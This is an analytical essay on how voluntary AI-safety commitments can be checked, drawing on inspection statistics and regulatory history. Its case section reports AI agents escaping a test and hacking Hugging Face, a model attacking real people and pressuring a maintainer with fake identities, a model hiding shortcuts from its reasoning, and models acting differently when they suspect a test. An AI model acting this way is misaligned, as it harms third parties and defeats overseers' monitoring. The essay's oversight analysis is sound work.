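Every row fits the inspectors' reports equally well. The data show that the first inspector is twice as good as the second, but not how good either is. To choose between the rows, a researcher has to assume something more, such as that the best inspectors find everything or that the probabilities follow a particular mathematical form. If she assumes the best inspectors find everything and they don't, her estimate of the violation rate will be too low.

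The method also assumes that the inspectors' plants are comparable. If managers send their best inspector to the worst plants, she will find more violations partly because those plants have more. Without random assignment, the researcher needs something that affects detection but not violations, perhaps an inspector's experience. The researcher must also assume that the stricter inspector's extra findings are real violations, not mistakes. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why its auditors miss so much.

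With only a handful of AI developers, it may be better to have two inspectors examine the same records separately. Suppose the first finds 20 violations and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second inspector has then found half of the violations on the first inspector's list. If the second also found half of all violations, the total is 30, including five that neither inspector found. This method works within a single company, but it will underestimate the total if some violations are hard for everyone to find. For example, two inspectors who rely on the same company logs will both miss whatever the logs leave out.

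### Checks that people can see coming

Checks can also mislead if people know when to expect them. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) measured this effect for American air pollution. Counties have to keep particulates below national limits, but to save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites measure them only one day in six, on a schedule it published in advance.

Zou used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. Between 2001 and 2013, particulate pollution near 1,193 such sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap grew to more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, which is when a county had most reason to worry. There was no gap near sites that took measurements every day. When a site closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days when the site would have been monitoring, which suggests that people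 had been suppressing pollution on those days.

Some of those people probably worked for local governments, which face costs if their county breaches the limits. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days than on unmonitored days to issue a public warning urging residents to drive less and save energy.

Zou found no significant gap at sites that took measurements one day in three, and suggested that more frequent monitoring might largely solve the problem. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that pollution at such sites was about 9% higher when they were offline. It did not accuse any particular site of cheating. Of the sites with worse air when offline, 18% met the national standard but would have breached it if the difference had counted. The EPA agreed to restrict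 access to the monitoring calendar.

Keeping the timing of checks secret does not help if the people being checked control the monitoring equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local agencies switched off air monitors when they expected high pollution. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. An AI company that runs its own logging system could create gaps in its records in the same way.

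The European Union's code of conduct on illegal hate speech shows how similar problems can affect a voluntary regime. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to the code with the European Commission in 2016, promising to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. To test them, civil society organisations and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal for several weeks and recorded what the companies did.

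The Commission published the results of each round. The companies removed 28% of the reported posts in the first round, in late 2016, then 59% in the second and 70% in the third. The rate peaked at 72% in the fourth round and was 71% in the fifth, 62.5% in the sixth and 63.6% in the seventh. The sixth and seventh results were published in 2021 and 2022.

The early rise may exaggerate how much the companies improved. Each round lasted a limited period, and many of the test reports came through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations that the companies already knew. A company that realised a test was under way could have given those reports priority and treated ordinary users' reports as before. Some test reports went through ordinary channels, where they were harder to recognise. Spreading all of them over the year and sending them from ordinary accounts would have made special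 treatment harder.

The later fall is also ambiguous because the companies in the test changed. TikTok, for example, joined the code in 2020. The organisations also chose which posts to report, so the removal rate measures how companies responded to those reports, not how much hate speech remained on their platforms. A refusal to remove a post was not always a violation, because a company could reasonably disagree that the post was illegal. With AI, the model itself may also behave differently when it suspects a test, even if its developer does not know about the test.

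### What a clean sample rules out

Even unannounced random checks that find no violations leave some room for doubt. Suppose the true violation rate is v and each check detects any violation it meets. The chance that n checks all come back clean is

**(1 − v)ⁿ**

If 5% of a company's records contain violations, 20 random checks will find none of them 36% of the time. If 15% do, the chance of 20 clean checks is 4%. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 20 clean checks rule out violation rates above about 14%.

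A convenient approximation is the "rule of three": after n clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If inspectors detect only half of the violations in the records they examine, the limit roughly doubles:

| Random checks with no violations found | Highest plausible rate if inspectors miss nothing | Highest plausible rate if they miss half |
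|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 30% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A low rate can still mean many violations. If people and programs access a company's model weights 100,000 times a year, 300 random checks could all come back clean even if 1,000 of those accesses were improper, and a thief might need only one. Random checks are much better at measuring how reliably a company performs a routine duty than at ruling out a rare disaster. Inspectors who want to catch a thief should also look at suspicious accesses, but exclude those results from their estimate of the overall rate.

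The checks must also be spread out. Suppose a company stopped monitoring its models for one week in a year. An inspector who checks one log entry from each of 20 randomly chosen days has about a one-in-three chance of picking a day in that week. If she checks 20 entries from a single random day, her chance is only about 2%.

### What outsiders could sample inside an AI company

An experiment like the one in Gujarat would not work if it assigned whole AI companies to different rules. There are only 20 ways to divide the six signatories of the Joint Commitment into two groups of three. Even if the three companies with random audits all did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. But each company has many records, and outsiders could sample those:

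| What to sample | What inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Whether the company ran the tests it had promised before release | There are too few for a precise estimate of a single company's habits |
| Records of safety tests | Whether repeating a test on the same version of the model gives the same result | The company must keep old versions and list all its tests |
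| Days during a training run | Whether monitoring was on and staff followed up alerts | The company usually controls the logs |
| Access logs for model weights | Whether each person or program had permission and a reason | A thief may avoid or alter the log |

For model releases, the small number of companies is partly an advantage. Suppose the industry releases 40 models in a year, and inspectors examine 20 at random and find no violations. By the same 5% standard, at most four of the other 20 could be in violation. That is 10% of all releases, a tighter limit than the rule of three gives. If the inspectors examine all 40, only the violations they fail to notice remain hidden.

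Repeat checks much like those in Gujarat could work for AI developers' test records. A developer would report the results of all its tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside evaluators would repeat a random 20%. Comparing the two sets of results would give an estimate of how often the developer's reports were wrong. Some differences could be honest, because AI models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators would need to repeat each test several times to see how much its results normally vary.

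If inspectors make 50 checks at each of six companies and find no violations, the 300 checks together put the average violation rate below about 1%, provided that the companies have similar numbers of records. But for any single company, the 50 checks only put the rate below about 6%. A legislator who wants to know which company is breaking its promises therefore needs several times as many checks as one who only wants the average.

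Random sampling also needs a complete list to draw from. A company could leave an embarrassing test off the list, and no sample of the remaining tests would reveal it. Inspectors could look for omissions by comparing the list with separate records, such as bills for computing power. A company could also alter records after learning which ones inspectors want. To detect this, inspectors could require the company to deposit a cryptographic hash of each file beforehand, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code would no longer match if anyone edited the file, but a match would not prove that the record was true to begin with.

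The Joint Commitment's external auditors could do much of this work if the companies did not choose which records the auditors examine, but any signatory could still refuse. Suppose five of the six signatories let the auditors examine everything and have kept all their commitments, while the sixth refuses. If each company has the same number of duties, the group's violation rate could be anywhere from zero to about 17%, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse.

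## How failures inside AI companies have come to light

As far as the public knows, nobody yet draws random samples from AI companies' records, so the available evidence is a handful of individual cases, most from the second half of 2026. Like medical case reports on single patients, these can show that a kind of failure happens but not how common it is. The most important details of each case are who discovered the problem, who published it and how long that took, whether the company had promised to disclose it, and what outsiders still don't know.

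### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and sets rules for redactions and outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing.

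In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in its models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by its own staff and AI systems.

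METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

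METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

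The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure acceleration that precisely. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers of the public version learned that Anthropic's estimate was below 2, but not that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above it.

This doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a commitment. The private report also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

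METR published this review on 5 November, 12 weeks after the August report, together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

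Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a description of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do it too. But the same information is also commercially valuable, so a company with no safety concerns would want to redact it too. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

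The terms of the review limited what Anthropic could hide. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, whereas if a company says nothing, they can't tell whether it has anything to report.

An October review had worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, and that they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto creates a selection effect, because readers of a favourable review can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

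Neither arrangement fully meets the definition of an independent check, since Anthropic controlled part of what METR could publish. METR still found something that nobody could have found from public documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators find out whether the redacted evidence is stronger.

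### A threshold met in a securities filing

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue if such a document misstates or omits a material fact. The act therefore creates a legal penalty for concealment, which voluntary pledges lack.

Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

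| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. |
| 2 November | It had in fact failed to notice such an acceleration in the past. It might "imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold. |

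Anthropic based the last statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this, because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. The day before, Anthropic had published a document saying it did not consider its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

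Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Someone who followed only the company's voluntary safety publications could have missed that it had met one of its own safety thresholds.

Of these cases, the filing is the clearest example of a binding law producing evidence about a voluntary regime, but it doesn't prove that the law was necessary. METR's findings came out between the second and third versions and may have prompted the change. Anthropic had also said it would soon publish more about trends in acceleration. The law also didn't produce the underlying evidence. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration the company expects. Securities law protects investors, so it applies to a safety problem only if the company is selling securities and the problem is material to them.

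### The pressure on self-assessment

Anthropic's self-assessment moved from "less than a factor of 2" to "met" in under three months. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, has described how capability thresholds put pressure on such assessments. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or to stop, its staff have a reason to read ambiguous evidence as showing that the model hasn't crossed it.

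A company can report a result below a threshold without lying. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the data. Suppose a company has five defensible methods, which give 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4. If it must take burdensome action at 2, it will find good arguments for one of the three methods that give a lower figure. Each step in the argument could survive review, and an outsider who saw only the chosen method could not detect the choice.

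Karnofsky's account is convenient for Anthropic, because it can justify loosening the consequences of crossing a threshold, as the company did in version 3 of its policy. It is also uncomfortable for an employee to describe, which makes it more credible. If he is right, companies should be more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. The November filing fits that prediction, but the threat of investor lawsuits or a real acceleration since August would also explain it. Companies would probably report honestly on a threshold with no consequences, but such a threshold would do little to reduce risk.

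### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known failure of 2026 became public because its victim noticed it. In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own, running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had escaped from an internal test of their cyber abilities.

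OpenAI gave few details at first. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account within days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the complete records of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study them, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* recounts. On 26 August the company published OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from which outsiders learned that it had missed earlier signs of trouble:

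| When | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet when they were not allowed to | 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue | 26 August |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Mid-July |
| 19 July | Agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems | 26 August |
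| 21 July | OpenAI identified the agents as its own | 21 July |

These details come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The June alert is the most relevant to detection rates. OpenAI's tool found suspicious activity, but the people who reviewed the alert misjudged it. An auditor who checked only whether the company had monitoring would have found no fault. OpenAI conceded in the report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

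In the report, OpenAI also admitted to other problems that outsiders would have struggled to uncover. It found that its training may have accidentally reinforced the behaviour, because models sometimes earned rewards after using methods they were not supposed to use. It also disclosed that agents had reached a customer of Modal Labs and an account at a service it did not name.

How much credit OpenAI deserves for disclosing the attack depends on what would have happened if it had kept quiet. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and was looking for whoever was responsible, so OpenAI could well have been found out. Even a purely self-interested company would disclose under those conditions, so the case provides little evidence about what a company does when its agents escape and no victim notices.

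No voluntary pledge clearly required the disclosure. The 2023 White House commitments called for companies to report on models they released, which would not cover an accident during internal testing. The Joint Commitment came two months after the disclosure. California requires companies to report some critical incidents to the state, but not to the public.

On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses the company of unlawful and unfair business practices, and alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access knowingly or "in willful blindness". The group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing anyone else to. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court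 to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

The complaint is an allegation, so it does not add to the evidence yet. It could if the case reaches the stage where a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. Alabama's attorney general has already issued a subpoena. Legal action may also discourage companies from publishing frank accounts of future accidents, because plaintiffs and prosecutors could use those accounts against them.

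### Warnings from staff

The same day, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the intrusion, two employees had emailed executives about inadequate security around the company's models. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced such concerns to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which means some took about four years to reach the public.

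Staff can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether anyone reads the alerts. Their emails are also dated, so a company can't easily argue that the problem was obvious only in hindsight. The two emails are good evidence that executives had heard of a security problem and chose to continue testing.

They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was unusually careless. Suppose staff at a large developer send executives 50 security warnings in a year, and an accident follows one of them. Reporters who investigate the accident will find that warning, and readers will wonder how anyone could have ignored it. The other 49 stay private, including any that executives acted on and any that turned out to be wrong. To judge how well the company responds to warnings, somebody would need to see all 50, or a random sample.

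Reporters also receive only some of the warnings raised inside AI companies, from people who kept the emails, were willing to risk their careers, and worked at a company that journalists were already investigating. A company with no leaked warnings may have had no problems, or its employees may be more loyal or more frightened.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, detected that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute had run a single challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the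 institute's figures.

The institute had made this public by 6 August. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute published about nine days after detection, the shortest gap in any of these cases where the discoverer was not the victim.

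Unusually, the institute was reporting on its own test as well as on two companies' models. It had run the test with internet access and without the models' cyber safeguards. It disclosed this set-up and did not blame the models. No company's pledge required it to publish. It may have published quickly partly because the Hugging Face case had made such incidents front-page news a week earlier.

Two further reports followed in October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario, in some of which the researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct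 "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could have blamed the institute's set-up, but it described its own model more harshly than the institute had in August.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. This is the rate for one challenge, with safeguards off, across a mixture of models, so it is not a general rate of misbehavior for such models. According to Dunton, neither company sells its model in the configuration that the institute tested. Still, this is the only one of the cases with a known denominator.

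### Mistakes that companies reported themselves

Companies have disclosed some failures without being prompted by a victim, tester or reporter. Google described one in October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to see whether it is cheating on a task. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, and Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

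In its August report, Anthropic admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively changed its earlier risk rating as a result. The previous report had given a more reassuring rating, which the company itself believed at the time.

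After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic then searched its past test transcripts for more incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in a second scan. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

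That is a far larger search than any outsider has made, and it correctly identified the four known incidents. But this is weak evidence that it would find incidents of a kind nobody has recognised yet, and the reviewer was a version of the model under review. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Before that discovery, the company had no such incidents on record because it had not looked for them.

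In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose, provided it was not silently omitting the worst of them. Readers can't tell from such disclosures alone whether they are typical of what companies know or a favourable selection.

The failures that have come to light may not be representative. Google's mistake harmed nobody outside the company, and the lesson supported a practice that Google already recommended, so publishing it carried little risk and may have helped its reputation. OpenAI's accident had a victim who was looking for the culprit, so it would probably have been discovered anyway. A serious failure with no outside victim is risky to disclose and unlikely to be discovered, and the earlier reasoning about incentives suggests that companies will hide such failures first. The eleven-month gap is the best counterexample,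 because it was embarrassing and outsiders would have had trouble finding it.

The cases also come from only a few companies. Anthropic appears in most of them, partly because it publishes reports of nearly 200 pages and gave METR access. A count of known failures would therefore make Anthropic look unusually dangerous.

A direct way to test whether a company discloses selectively is to compare what it published with what it knew. METR did this once, for one section of one report, and found the public version more reassuring than the private one. Companies have described a few incidents of problematic behaviour by AI agents in detail, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents. Most of these may be trivial or false alarms, but outsiders have no sample to judge from.

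### When models suspect a test

Random selection, unannounced timing and freedom to publish are not enough if the model can detect a test. A factory in Gujarat could clean up for an auditor's visit only if its managers knew about it, but an AI model can sometimes detect a test from the task itself, even when its developer has not disclosed it.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, and in none that it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in half of the tests, testers will see bad behaviour in 5% of them. If a later version is suspicious in 96%, they will see it in only 0.4%. The measured rate will have fallen by more than 90% without any change in behaviour outside the laboratory.

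In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility is different from believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still behave the same way. In its October report, the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replayed scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. Either better training or this greater awareness of testing would explain the lower rate of attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

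Testers could discard the runs in which a model voiced suspicion. If that happened in 96% of 1,000 runs, 40 would remain. If none of those 40 showed bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5% by the rule of three, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 usable runs. The 40 would also be unrepresentative, since they are probably the tasks that looked least like a test.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Google's accident showed that training can remove a subject from a model's written reasoning without removing the behaviour. If a developer penalised models for mentioning tests, deliberately or by mistake, the models would write down fewer suspicions and their test results would look more trustworthy.

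A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may attack a real system, thinking it is simulated, and testers would then overestimate how willing it is to cause harm. In the UK replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real made no difference, which counts against that explanation for this model, though it may not have believed the researchers.

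One alternative is to sample records of real use, where a model that classifies its task as real would be correct. Those records belong to the companies and their customers, so outsiders would need permission, which voluntary regimes let companies refuse.

### The cases by route of discovery

These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of noncompliance, because nobody knows how many similar failures remain undiscovered. In several cases, it isn't clear that a company broke a promise. The earlier method of comparing two inspectors' lists can't estimate that number of undiscovered failures, because it requires both inspectors to search the same set of events, and victims, reporters and auditors look for different things.

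| Route of discovery | Case | Who published it, and how fast | Did a voluntary commitment call for disclosure? | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator with access | Anthropic's August report understated its acceleration | METR, 12 weeks after the report | Partly: Anthropic's policy provides for outside review | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Securities law | Anthropic met its acceleration threshold | Anthropic, in its third filing in 15 days | A binding law applied | Which future models, how much acceleration and when |
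| Victim | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face in mid-July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | None that clearly covered internal tests | Missed warnings, until 26 August |
| Staff and reporters | Employees had warned OpenAI's executives | The New York Times, months after the emails | No | How many other warnings there were, and what became of them |
| Government tester | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted real people and organisations | The UK institute, about nine days after detection | No | How often the versions on sale would do the same |
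| Company's own review | Anthropic's classifiers had a gap | Anthropic, after eleven months without noticing | Yes, in general terms: its policy calls for risk reports | Whether other gaps remain |
| Company, unprompted | Google penalised a model's written reasoning by mistake | Google, in October | No | How often such mistakes happen |

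## Codes of practice and pledges: did the voluntary period inform the law?

It is too early to know how legislators will judge the record of voluntary AI regimes. In other fields, governments have already had to decide whether to replace an industry's voluntary pledges with a law. The data officials had collected largely determined how well the voluntary period informed that decision.

### The car makers' agreement of 1998

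In 1998 ACEA, the trade association of European car makers, promised the European Commission that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about 25% below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. The Commission said it would consider a law if the industry missed its targets.

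Few voluntary regimes have had better data than the EU's for cars. Every model already had to pass a laboratory test before it went on sale, and a 2000 EU decision required governments to collect the official result for each newly registered car. The Commission published the averages, so makers could not leave out their worst models.

ACEA's members reached an interim target for 2003 about three years early, but progress was then too slow. The average for all makers fell from about 172 grams in 2000 to 163 in 2004, or roughly 2 grams a year. To reach 140 by 2008, it would have had to fall by almost 6 grams a year. In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would legislate. The average in 2008 was about 154, so the industry had cut about 32 of the 46 grams it had promised to cut.

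In April 2009, the EU adopted a binding rule that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. From 2019, a manufacturer paid €95 per car sold for every gram above its target. One that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 3 grams would owe €285 million.

Individual targets fixed a weakness in the agreement, which had been a collective promise. The official figures showed that the industry was failing, but no company had a duty of its own to break. The figures were also little help in estimating additionality, the effect of the agreement itself. Over the same period, diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre, rose from under a quarter of new cars to about half. Fuel taxes and oil prices would have encouraged some of that shift without any agreement.

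A more serious problem emerged later. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the laboratory results with fuel records from hundreds of thousands of drivers in its series *From Laboratory to Road*. Its 2016 edition found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Applying those percentages to the official averages gives a rough estimate of what happened on the road:

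| Grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory average | 170 | 120 | −29% |
| Gap between laboratory and road | 9% | 42% | |
| Implied average on the road | 185 | 170 | −8% |

The drivers were not a random sample, and some, such as company car drivers, may drive faster than most people. That could make the gap look too large in any one year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap more than quadrupled. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test and to make full use of its tolerances.

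Most of the growth in the gap between test and road emissions came after the target became binding. A penalty per gram of CO2 gave manufacturers a stronger reason to reduce the measured figure as cheaply as possible. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their fuel use. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test.

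The voluntary period therefore gave lawmakers accurate information about compliance with the target but misleading information about pollution, and they then wrote the same test into the law. An AI regime that judged companies by their scores on a fixed set of safety benchmarks would risk misleading lawmakers about safety in the same way.

### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations in England chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, such as cutting salt or putting calorie counts on menus. More than 700 eventually joined. They wrote their own delivery plans and yearly progress reports, which the Department of Health published. Several health organisations, including the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign the alcohol pledges because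 they considered them too weak and hard to measure.

The department also funded an independent evaluation by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Its researchers asked whether companies had already been doing what they pledged, a question that evaluations of voluntary regimes often omit. In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015), Knai, Petticrew and colleagues compared companies' plans and progress reports with other evidence of the companies' actions. They then judged whether the deal had probably brought about each action, might have done so, or had only given the company a place to report it.

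The researchers concluded that most of the food actions had probably been under way already, and they reached a similar conclusion about the alcohol pledges. Many pledges also relied on giving people information, which does less to change diets or drinking than measures such as higher prices. Progress reports were often missing or too vague to use.

This method is inexpensive and needs no comparison group, which would make it useful for AI. But it can understate a regime's effect if a company begins an action shortly before signing because it knows the pledge is coming, and overstate the effect if an action that began after signing had been planned for years. Dated internal documents would help to identify these cases, but the researchers had mostly public documents, supplemented by interviews.

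Even a numerical pledge was hard to evaluate. Alcohol companies promised to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. (A British unit is 8 grams of pure alcohol.) An official interim report in 2014 credited them with already removing 1.3 billion. Holmes, Angus and Meier argued in the *BMJ* in 2015 that the evaluation was flawed and could not separate the pledge's effect from other changes in the drinks people bought. The companies met the target only if their own actions caused the fall in units sold.

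Researchers had a better comparison for salt, because the Food Standards Agency had run its own voluntary programme before the deal, with targets for many types of food and close monitoring. Laverty and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, found that men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year from 2003 to 2010, but by only 0.11 grams a year after 2011. Among women, the yearly fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. They estimated that the slowdown had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018.

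That estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, but companies may have made the easiest cuts first. If the estimate is even roughly right, the deal was worse than the voluntary programme it replaced. Comparing the deal with no programme at all would not have shown this.

The deal lapsed after the 2015 general election, the same year the main evaluations appeared. In March 2016 the government announced a tax on sugary drinks, which took effect in 2018. The tax followed a long campaign about sugar and childhood obesity, and ministers did not present it as a response to the evaluations. The evaluations provided unusually good evidence about additionality but had little visible influence on what the government did next.

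### Automated driving in the United States

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates American vehicle safety, invited developers of self-driving systems to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Its guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, listed 12 subjects to cover, such as how a car detects objects and what it does when the system fails. NHTSA neither approved nor checked the assessments.

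In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber did not publish a self-assessment until that November. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, found serious shortcomings in how Uber had managed safety. In its 2019 report, it noted that only 16 developers had submitted self-assessments and recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate them.

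The assessments could show that a company had written something about each subject. They contained no common measure, so NHTSA could not use them to compare companies or notice that one was getting worse. A bill to require safety assessments passed the House of Representatives in 2017 but never became law.

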